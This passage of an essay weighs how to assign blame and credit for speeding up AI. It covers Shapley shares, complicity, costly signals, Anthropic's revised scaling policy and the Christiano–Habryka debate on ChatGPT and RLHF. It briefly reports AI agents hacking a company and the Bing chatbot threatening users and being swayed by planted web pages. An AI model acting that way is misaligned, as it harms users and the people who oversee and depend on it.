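Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, are less happy with Shapley shares because whoever contributes most to a joint task tends to get the most blame when it goes wrong, which can seem unfair to a hard-working colleague. They consider systems in which an AI makes routine decisions and passes doubtful ones to a person. If the AI fails to flag a case and gets it wrong, they hold the AI and the designers of its flagging mechanism responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake. This relies on a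 judgment about what a responsible system should do, and it gives up the idea that someone is responsible only if acting differently would have changed the outcome.

### Who is on the list

The formula doesn't determine who counts as a party, so that has to be decided first. In the case where any one lab is enough, suppose we add a company that makes chips all three labs need. The harm now requires the chip maker and at least one lab. The chip maker adds 6 points in every order except the quarter where it comes first, so its share is 4.5, and each lab's share falls from 2 to 0.5. If we also add a group of investors the labs can't do without, the chip maker and the investor group carry 2.7 points each and each lab's share falls to 0.2, though the labs' behavior hasn't changed in either case.

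Comparing the labs only with one another doesn't help much, because adding the chip maker also changes their relative shares. In the chase, A's share was four times B's. With the chip maker on the list, A and the chip maker carry 2.5 points each and the two pursuers 0.5 each, so A's share is five times B's. Baier and colleagues say that their values measure responsibility only within a given model and people should not compare them across models.

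Splitting or merging parties causes a similar problem. If any one lab is enough and B merges with C, the two remaining parties get 3 points each. The merger cuts the combined share of B and C from 4 to 3 and raises A's from 2 to 3. Sempere reports the same effect in an example where a government vaccinates people and a small charity sends them reminders, which lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

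People can also get a share by doing nothing. Sempere considers an organization with one job to fill and several qualified applicants who have nothing else to do. With three applicants, the organization gets 75% of the value of the work and each applicant gets about 8%, including the two who were turned down. If the job is at an AI lab and the work is harmful, the rejected applicants are as much to blame as the person who does it. Leaving the rejected applicants out of the calculation avoids this, but then the lab and its new employee each carry half the blame, and the employee's share is six times as large because the lab stopped considering other people.

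It is unclear even whether safety researchers deserve blame or credit. If a lab would add 8 points of risk without its safety team and adds 6 with it, the lab's share is 7 and the team's is −1, or one point of credit. But if the lab would have given up without the team's work because it could not have sold its model, the lab and the team carry 3 points of blame each, even though the researchers did the same work and the total risk is still 6 points.

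This also shows how much a party's share depends on what we assume it would have done if it hadn't taken part. If lab A had not raced, it might have closed, and its researchers might have gone to work for B and C. It might have kept its staff and built less dangerous products. Or, as Mu and Najib assume about the cars, it might have done everything it could to prevent the harm.

A defender of shares can reply that the purpose of assigning credit or blame often determines who belongs on the list of contributors. A court deciding damages can list the companies that broke a rule, and a regulator can list those it has power over. This is reasonable, but it makes the shares depend partly on the purpose chosen, and a company that wants less blame will argue for a longer list.

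The other practical problem is that the Shapley value requires many more counterfactual estimates than the difference-made view, so it doesn't help people who turn to shares because they find counterfactuals too speculative. The difference-made view requires an estimate of what would have happened without one lab, while the Shapley value requires an estimate of the risk for every possible group, which means seven estimates for three labs and more than a million for twenty parties. Nobody can observe any of these cases except the one in which everybody took part.

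An older doubt is whether blame always divides into shares. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to a stew. The flavor comes from the way the ingredients combine, so it makes no sense to say what percentage came from the carrots. Cooper would presumably reject the requirement that individual shares add up to the whole.

### Shares as a guide to action

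Suppose a funder can pay labs to hold back. When any one lab is enough to create the risk, paying only A removes none of it, although A's share is 2 points. In the chase, paying A removes all 6 points, although its share is 4. Paying only B removes nothing, while paying both B and C removes all 6, although their shares add up to 2. The funder would waste money by treating a lab's share of the blame as the amount of risk its restraint would remove.

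Sempere nevertheless recommends that people try to maximize their Shapley value. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15 units, or each can separately fund one worth 10. If both choose the joint project, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, which looks better than 10, but the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximizing Shapley value leads them to choose the separate projects, which produce more in total.

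This works only while both decisions are open. If Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project, Alice can complete it and add 15 units, or fund her own project and add 10. She should complete the joint project, but she won't if she compares her 7.5-unit share of it with the 10 units from her own. One answer is to count as parties only those who can still change their minds, and to treat everyone else's decisions as fixed. Alice is then the only party, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

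*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a forum post in favor of Shapley values, drew a long argument, in which the author replied that large funders are seldom the last to decide, because others watch what they do and adjust the following year. AI labs are also seldom the last to decide, since they release new models every few months and follow one another closely. A lab that treats its rivals' plans as fixed may be ignoring its own influence on them.

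But the critics also gave an example where shares mislead even though no one has decided yet. Three teams can each spend 2 units on an attempt that has a 50% chance of producing something worth 8, and a second success adds nothing. After costs, one attempt is worth 2 units on average, two are also worth 2, and three are worth only 1. When all three teams try, each has a Shapley value of a third of a unit. If every team goes ahead whenever its share is positive, all three will try, which is one too many. The critics suggested that the teams should talk and agree on how many should try. The post's author eventually conceded that "Shapley values are the wrong tool" and edited the post, but still maintained that ordinary counterfactual reasoning handles cooperation badly.

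Parfit's trapped miners illustrate a more general reason for doubt. If all five possible rescuers join in, each has a Shapley value of 20 lives, while the one who could leave to save ten other people would get only those ten. Shapley values therefore favor staying, as equal division did. This can be fixed by counting the most lives that each possible group could have saved, including those ten. His share is then 28 if he leaves and 26 if he stays, so he leaves. The gap of 2 is a fifth of the ten extra lives, because he comes last in a fifth of the orders in which the five could join. Comparing his shares therefore gives the same answer as comparing the total lives saved, but takes more work.

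## The view that conduct is judged, whatever difference it made

Counterfactual impact and Shapley values both depend on guesses about events that never happened. On the third view, people are responsible for their conduct, including what they knowingly take part in, what they promise and what they lead others to expect.

### Taking part

The philosopher Christopher Kutz defends a version of this view in *Complicity* (2000). Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that one helps others commit. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, and the firestorm was so large that no single crew made a noticeable difference to it. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, almost none of the thousands of airmen who destroyed the city would bear any responsibility for it.

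Kutz holds each airman accountable for what they all did together, because each intended to do his part in it. An airman can intend this without wanting the result. A navigator who hated the raid but plotted the course anyway still meant to do his part. By the same reasoning, Glover's weapons scientist would share responsibility for the weapons even though someone else would have taken the job.

Kutz's theory applies more easily inside a company than between companies. A lab's employees knowingly work on a common project, but OpenAI isn't trying to help Google. Kutz treats harms people cause without a shared plan, such as pollution from millions of drivers, as a harder case. So his theory gives stronger grounds for blaming a researcher for her own lab's models than for blaming a lab for the whole race.

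Complicity also requires that the joint activity be wrong. Someone who helps with a vaccination campaign, for example, is not complicit in it. Whether building frontier AI is wrong depends partly on how dangerous it is, so applying this view still requires some estimate of the risk. At least at first sight, it does not require an estimate of what everyone else would have done.

Benton describes safety researchers who feel caught between the two ways of thinking. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they continue, they "risk participating in enormous harm themselves". A researcher could be complicit even if she is right that someone less conscientious would replace her.

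Judging conduct also reduces the role of luck. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had no incident as severe, and Benton thinks this was partly luck. If the two companies took similar precautions, they deserve similar blame for those precautions, whichever one had the accident.

### What outsiders can check

The practical argument for this view is that people can sometimes observe conduct. On the web page that records changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of safety tests in 2024 finished three days late by its own rules, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anyone can check whether a deadline was missed, but nobody can measure whether those three days changed when powerful AI will arrive. They probably didn't, so the conduct that is easiest to check may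 matter least.

Outsiders also want to know what a company will do later, and a statement of good intentions costs nothing. A costly signal is a statement or act that is believable because the sender pays a price for it or for going back on it. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner distinguish four kinds in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University:

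- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, such as a promise to test models before release.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, whatever happens later. A company might build an expensive facility for testing AI systems.
- Installment costs fall due over time. A company could agree to continuing checks on how it uses the AI chips in its data centers.
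- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can earn them back by behaving as promised. A company might spend more to build a model whose reasoning people can inspect, and recover the money if that makes the model more useful.

Outsiders can learn different things from these signals. Tying hands carries no penalty until the sender breaks the commitment, so it works only if somebody will then penalize the sender. Building a testing facility proves that a company was willing to spend money, but once the facility is built, the company is as tempted to race as before. Installments are more informative about the present, because outsiders can see when they stop. The CSET report puts Anthropic's delayed release of Claude in this category.

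*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises further problems: some signals are easy to fake, the same signal can mean different things in different settings, and meanings shift as people respond to incentives. For example, a published safety framework was evidence about a company in 2023, when hardly any company had one, but it is much weaker evidence now that California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish them.

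### The race to the top

Anthropic's founding argument, that a careful company at the frontier could make everyone safer, relies on signals of this kind. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which said what safeguards it would need before building or releasing more capable models. Announcing a rewritten version, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them.

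The argument also needs a reason why the careful company has to build frontier models at all. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several: some dangers may appear only in very advanced systems, some safety methods work only on large models, and if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require large models.

Some evidence suggests that the plan worked. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, that some companies built similar filters to block help with biological weapons, and that the policies influenced later laws. But the company is assessing its own plan, and others might have acted without it. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, was already developing and promoting such policies with METR in 2023. Credit for the race to the top, like blame for speeding up AI, therefore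 depends on an uncertain judgment about what would have happened otherwise.

The safeguards that spread were also fairly cheap. Anthropic says it could introduce its own at reasonable cost, but that the much stronger ones it had planned for later models might be impossible without collective action. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises "a significant effort" to match it, provided that this would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. The company doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime. Companies seem willing to copy one another's cheap safeguards, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that they would copy safeguards that required a sacrifice.

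### Refusing to take part

Some critics think joining the race is wrong even if it improves the other racers. In his resignation statement, which Revkin reproduces, Coxon says that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He calls this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". He also asks researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

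Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that companies should not be making such a decision alone. That objection is about authority and consent, and it would stand even if Anthropic had never sped up AI development.

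Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon left the industry and Hubinger stayed, although they agree on most of the facts.

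Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 12% without a careful company in the race and 10% with it. The company deserves enormous credit if we judge it by the difference it made, because two percentage points of eight billion people is 160 million lives in expectation. But if we judge it by what it takes part in, it is helping to run a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and hardly any of those people agreed to that. We wouldn't accept a nuclear company running a reactor that dangerous on the grounds that its competitor's reactor is slightly worse.

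If the two points are real, staying out to avoid complicity is a terrible choice. But the estimate would come from the company itself, and Bengio writes that each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy the technology morally. If each joins the race for this reason, more companies end up racing.

Bengio's call for staff to leave is gentler than its title. He says he isn't judging those who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than the public to bring about change. His argument is also partly about results. He thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and he wants people to join efforts like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He therefore has an interest in the matter, though it is hardly comparable to a frontier lab's. Someone who accepted his view of LawZero's prospects could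 follow his advice without believing in complicity.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Judging whether a company kept a promise can be difficult, even though it should be simpler than judging complicity, since one can compare what the company said with what it did. In the longest-running dispute about Anthropic, for example, many people believed the company had promised not to "push the frontier", meaning it would not release a model more capable than any its competitors had made public.

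The written evidence is limited. *Core views* (2023) says that Anthropic generally does not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also says the company must "make every effort" to keep safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies, but warns that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying outdated systems. None of this rules out releasing the best model on the market.

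People say they heard much stronger statements in private. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the document, one commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the race but not lead it, to avoid accelerating it. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled getting the impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly had a similar impression.

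In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat its competitors on most of the common benchmarks. When people complained, some employees said that staying behind the frontier had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. Defenders added that the critics had treated a passing remark about the company's wishes as a promise. The critics found it odd that so many people had shared the same misunderstanding for several years and that it had benefited the company.

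Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had the same impression as the investors. He accepts that Anthropic may not have strictly promised anything, but says it should have known what people believed and that they were making major life decisions based on it. He quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who thinks that talk of not pushing the frontier did more than the scaling policy to help recruit people worried about safety.

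Although there is little public evidence of an explicit promise, there is a good deal of evidence that people at Anthropic created an expectation, and that may be enough for blame. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who negligently leads others to rely on a false expectation must take reasonable steps to prevent their loss, even without having promised anything. A timely warning is often enough. If the accounts of these conversations are accurate, Anthropic owed its recruits and investors a warning before it released Claude 3, and the critics know of none.

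### The revised scaling policy

The scaling policy is a better test, because the promise was in writing. In the policy's first version, Anthropic promised to stop building larger models, or to hold back their release, if it could not keep up with the safety procedures those models required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

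Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay models in two situations. One is when it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs. Neither applies in a close race against a careless competitor, where a delay would have the greatest downside. A later revision clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

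Anthropic's main reason is that risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also found that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It introduced stricter protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

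Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation, since a strict promise can make people less honest about whether they have triggered it.

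Whether the revision broke a promise depends on how firm the promise was. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, and the second version said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. But in that case Anthropic was supposed to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz objects that the new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first. He also quotes Hubinger telling a critic of the original policy that its conditions for pausing were "very clear", and that anyone who doubted this had not read it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Thomas says that he and other employees showed poor judgment in making the commitments sound firmer than they were.

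Oliver Habryka, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still be held to account for breaking its word. This seems to me too strong only when applied to people who, like Karnofsky, treated the policy as an experiment from the start.

Karnofsky and the critics disagree partly about what promises are for. Karnofsky wishes people would judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that change itself is bad. Mowshowitz answers that public anger was the only thing enforcing the commitments. In the CSET report's terms, the policy tied Anthropic's hands only to the extent that other people would react to a change. If nobody minds when a company withdraws a commitment, the company risks nothing by making one, and outsiders learn nothing from it.

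Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. He also promised that if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, he would say publicly that he had been wrong. After dropping the pledge, Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks, which may meet that condition.

### Good conduct that does harm

Judging people by their conduct can reward those who mean well but do damage. One lab might keep every promise, publish frank reports on its risks and build models so good that its rivals release their own two months sooner. Another might break a promise to test a model that hardly anyone uses. The first lab would have the better record, but it would probably have done far more harm.

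Blaming companies for breaking promises can also discourage them from making any. One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety".

A standard of reasonable care would partly address both problems. The law punishes a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, whether or not he had promised to stay sober, meant well or shared the road with other drunks. Applied to AI, the standard would require a lab to take the precautions that a sensible developer with the same knowledge would take. A lab couldn't escape it by staying silent, and sincerity would be no defense. Kutz's theory is similar here, since a researcher who joins a lab to make it safer still intends to take part in what the lab does.

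A drunk driver who stays at home doesn't make other drunk drivers more dangerous, but Anthropic's case for revising its policy is that a careful lab's withdrawal might make the other labs more dangerous. Anyone who judges only conduct has to say that the lab should stop even if that increases the risk to everyone else. Many philosophers who believe in strict duties allow exceptions when keeping them would be disastrous enough, and extinction surely qualifies. To apply that exception, they need to know what the other labs would do.

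## How much ChatGPT and the research behind it sped things up

ChatGPT is the subject of the best-documented attempt to estimate how much one step sped up the arrival of powerful AI, given what other labs would have done without it. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022. Within a few months, people who had worried about AI risk for years were arguing online about how much safety researchers were to blame for its success.

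The argument was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people pick the better of a model's answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers by how much people will like them, and the developers then train the original model to get high scores.

Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for safety reasons. He expected that the simplest ways of controlling powerful AI would depend on people judging its actions, but most researchers at the time thought such judgments were too expensive to be practical for training. He wanted to show that it could be done, so that he and others could move on to harder problems, such as what to do when people can't easily tell whether an answer is good. But a model that does what people want is also easier to sell, and RLHF's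 inventors sped up AI to the extent that the method contributed to ChatGPT's success. Huyen (2023) wrote that most explanations of that success credited ChatGPT's data and computing power or its chat interface, and often glossed over technical ideas such as RLHF.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Christiano published a defense of his work in early 2023 and later added a note guessing that he had been among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

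Oliver Habryka thought the damage was much greater. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found that estimate unreasonable because investment also depended on Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI, Google's decisions, the release of GPT-3, the supply of good chips and much else. He argued that if each of these factors got credit on the same scale, the total would far exceed the actual investment.

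Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies like Google. He thought this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on how well AI products did. Product performance could therefore account for $50 billion to $125 billion, of which $10 billion was between 8% and 20%. He considered that a reasonable share for the most successful AI product so far.

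Christiano had been using a narrower definition of AI investment. Adding $10 billion to a total of $200 billion to $500 billion is a rise of 2% to 5%, which he was happy to accept. He also withdrew part of his objection about the total. If a hundred independent factors each move investment up or down by $10 billion, they partly cancel out, so the typical overall swing is $100 billion rather than $1 trillion.

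He estimated that a 2% to 5% rise in investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only one year. He was evidently assuming diminishing returns, because if progress rose in proportion to spending, one year of the increase would produce 1 to 2.6 weeks of extra progress. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks.

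Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general-purpose AI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. When analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half. An estimate in weeks doesn't capture his bigger worry, which was that Google and Microsoft were now racing each other. He considered both companies less careful than the leading labs.

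Both men were guessing, and the investment total was especially uncertain. Another participant pointed out that $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, which seemed more than any one technology company could absorb in a year. He guessed that the major companies together would invest about that much. A smaller total doesn't necessarily make ChatGPT less important, though. If ChatGPT still added $10 billion, investment would rise by 20% or more, and Christiano's method would give more weeks of acceleration.

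### What would have replaced RLHF

The two men disagreed more about RLHF than about ChatGPT. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least 4 to 8 weeks of acceleration. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good conversations. If so, RLHF contributed very little to the acceleration.

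Christiano's main evidence was that OpenAI had released two versions of the model behind ChatGPT, one with supervised training and one with RLHF, and the difference between them was modest. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, that it was aimed directly at the public rather than at software developers, and that few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Others pointed out that developers had already had access to a version that followed instructions well, and it had caused no comparable excitement. But one user who had tried to hold conversations with the supervised version said that ChatGPT was clearly better from the day it came out.

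Habryka replied that good example conversations are hard to produce, and that supervised training gives developers less control over what a model must never say. He considered this the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Google's experience gives him some support. According to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, Google's co-founder said the company had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". This suggests preventing bad answers mattered more commercially than slightly improving the average answer.

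In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, ran on an early version of OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, and it insulted and threatened some users. Gwern Branwen argued from indirect evidence that Microsoft had rushed it out without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method after RLHF had turned a stronger model than ChatGPT's into a product that was not commercially viable, which would make RLHF very valuable.

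One reply was that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that Google's LaMDA, a chatbot built without RLHF, did not. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant pages to influence its answers. It is also unclear whether Microsoft skipped RLHF. Its most detailed description of the training doesn't mention the method, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the chatbot needed more training. But The New Yorker reported that there had been some RLHF. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the chatbot running. The episode is good evidence that a hurried substitute for RLHF can fail in public, but Christiano's claim was about a carefully made substitute.

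Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether someone else would have used RLHF. Christiano said that the team behind ChatGPT, under John Schulman, specialized in reinforcement learning and would have done the same thing or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stopped if people had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted an example of RLHF being used by a company with no connection to Christiano's work. DeepMind had used it to build a chatbot called Sparrow, which it announced in September 2022, but one of the project's senior researchers was Geoffrey Irving, who had led the work on language models at OpenAI before Christiano took over the team.

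Part of this dispute is about how many researchers to imagine working on something else. Christiano alone was probably replaceable, but if every safety-minded researcher had refused to work on RLHF, the delay would have been longer, because at first they were most of the people working on it.

### The larger claim about GPT-2 and GPT-3

Christiano thought a better argument against safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models in the first place. Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of a program for new safety researchers, made this argument at length in 2025, relying heavily on Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He holds Dario Amodei and his colleagues, several of whom later founded Anthropic, responsible for removing most of the obstacles. Ellen acknowledges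 that his analysis isn't balanced.

Work on RLHF was one reason for building bigger models. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss human values with it and give it feedback. GPT-2, released that year, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In January 2020 Amodei and several colleagues published a paper on "scaling laws" showing that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters. GPT-3 followed in May with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

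According to Hao, Amodei insisted on training GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. At the time, a model that needed a few dozen was considered large. Some colleagues doubted that this would work or wanted to go more gradually. Hao also reports that GPT-2 helped pay for GPT-3. A demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 softened the opposition of Bill Gates, the last senior figure at Microsoft to resist a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Ellen argues that without that money OpenAI might have run short of computing power.

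Ellen also blames the researchers for publishing. Anyone who read the papers on scaling laws and GPT-3 could see that spending more on computing power would produce a better model. Other labs no longer had to take the risk of finding that out themselves.

### When rivals began to invest

The claim that this work saved years rests on what rivals did with the same opportunity. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all of these models, and published it in 2017. Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, says the company then "underinvested" and didn't take the idea as seriously as it should have. Hao writes that Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, urged his division after GPT-3 to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but that the company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them.

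Hao reports similar evidence from other companies. Researchers at Meta asked for more resources after GPT-3, but their leaders weren't interested, and the company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, disliked OpenAI's approach. Large Chinese companies added language models to their existing research without making them the priority. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team there would have received $1 billion without explaining exactly what the product would be and what it would be good for. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, nobody besides OpenAI put enormous sums into scaling until ChatGPT came out.

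Rivals were already building large language models before ChatGPT came out. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that Google's DeepMind had produced a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of GPT-3's publication. Meta released one as good as GPT-3 to researchers after 23 months. In between, the Chinese company Baidu and the South Korean company Naver trained comparable models, and in April 2022 Google announced PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

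Hao's account and this record are compatible. The computing power for a model like GPT-3 cost only about $1 million to $10 million, which Google, Meta and Baidu could afford without much conviction, while ChatGPT led companies to spend billions.

All of these models came after GPT-3, though, so they may have been responses to it. DeepMind had already begun to scale up its language models, but Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The author of the Rethink Priorities study estimated how much earlier GPT-3 arrived than experts would have expected, by combining three figures:

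| Basis of the estimate | Months early | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in computing power for typical models | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually large models | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's impression | 12 | 20% |
| Weighted average | 11 | |

Changing the weights moves the answer by almost two years, even with the same trend. He then estimated that GPT-3 had brought forward Google's and DeepMind's own scaling work by about six months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. His figure was lower partly because Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. She thought somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale but couldn't say when.

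Six months is much less than Ellen's few years, but the study estimates only when another lab would have trained a model as capable as GPT-3. Ellen's estimate is for when someone would have made a product like ChatGPT, which also required a company willing to release it.

Sundar Pichai has guessed that Google would have launched its own chatbot a few months later, which suggests that the world would not have waited years for a company willing to release one. NDTV quotes him saying in October 2025 that Google was working on a chatbot when ChatGPT came out but had not yet made it good enough to release. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that he said Google had such systems early and chose to hold them back.

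Pichai presumably prefers to describe Google as careful rather than slow, but its later record casts some doubt on his estimate. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* recalls reports that Google's management declared a "code red" and that Pichai moved several teams to AI work. Even so, Google did not open its chatbot, Bard, to the public until March 2023. Bouchard, who thinks merging Google's two AI labs mattered most to its recovery, dates the launch of Gemini, Google's answer to GPT-4, to December 6, 2023. If Google needed a year to respond in an emergency, it might have needed considerably longer without one. A cautious Google chatbot might also have attracted far fewer users and much less investment than ChatGPT did.

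An Anthropic employee told Ellen that many of his factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but did not go into detail. Another reader agreed that GPT-3 had clearly accelerated AI but thought this was good, because waiting for cheaper chips would have made later progress more abrupt. Ellen replied that the race itself had increased investment in chips.

### What an earlier boom is worth in weeks

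Christiano suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT moved forward in time, and how far. This helps explain how a few months' difference in one product's release could shift AI development by only a few weeks.

Suppose that a boom in investment makes AI progress r times as fast as before, and that an action starts the boom d weeks earlier. If powerful AI requires a fixed amount of progress, it then arrives earlier by

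d × (1 − 1/r) weeks.

For example, if the boom doubles the pace and starts ten weeks earlier, powerful AI arrives five weeks earlier. Most of the dispute is about which row and column of this table to use:

| The boom starts earlier by | Pace rises 10% | Pace rises 50% | Pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 5 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
| 1 year | 4.7 weeks | 17 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 3 years | 14 weeks | 1 year | 1.5 years |

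Christiano thought that if ChatGPT had not shown people what language models could do, the release of GPT-4 probably would have. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. For a 15-week head start to bring powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, as Christiano estimated, the boom would have to raise the pace of progress by between 7% and 36%. For Habryka's low estimate of 8 weeks, the pace would have to more than double. His high estimate of 16 weeks would be impossible however large the boom, because it is longer than the head start. Habryka's higher figures can therefore be right only if GPT-4 would not have set off the same boom, or would have come out later without ChatGPT. If Ellen is right about the years, even a small increase in pace would have brought powerful AI forward by months.

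The formula assumes that a later boom would have been equally strong. It might have been stronger, because chips would have been cheaper and better by then and companies could have scaled up faster. In that case, the table overstates the acceleration. Christiano expected this kind of catch-up to cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down in these early years.

These estimates also overlap, so adding them would count some weeks more than once. ChatGPT would not have come out at the end of 2022 without GPT-3, so any figure for GPT-3 includes some of ChatGPT's effect. Similarly, a figure for ChatGPT includes whatever RLHF contributed to it.

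Investment has since grown enormously. When Brin spoke at Stanford in December 2025, its president, Jonathan Levin, said that hundreds of billions of dollars were going into AI infrastructure, "even at the level of individual companies". Spending on that scale makes Habryka's higher estimate of how much the boom sped up progress more plausible. But it also shows how much money was available to anyone who could demonstrate a useful product, which makes it harder to believe that the boom would have come years later without OpenAI.

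Google's recovery is similarly ambiguous. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, Fortune (2025) wrote that Google was no longer behind. So other companies could acquire OpenAI's skills, but Google made most of this progress after ChatGPT had given it a reason to hurry. Google's internal plans from the autumn of 2022 would be better evidence of what it would have done without ChatGPT than anything it has released since.

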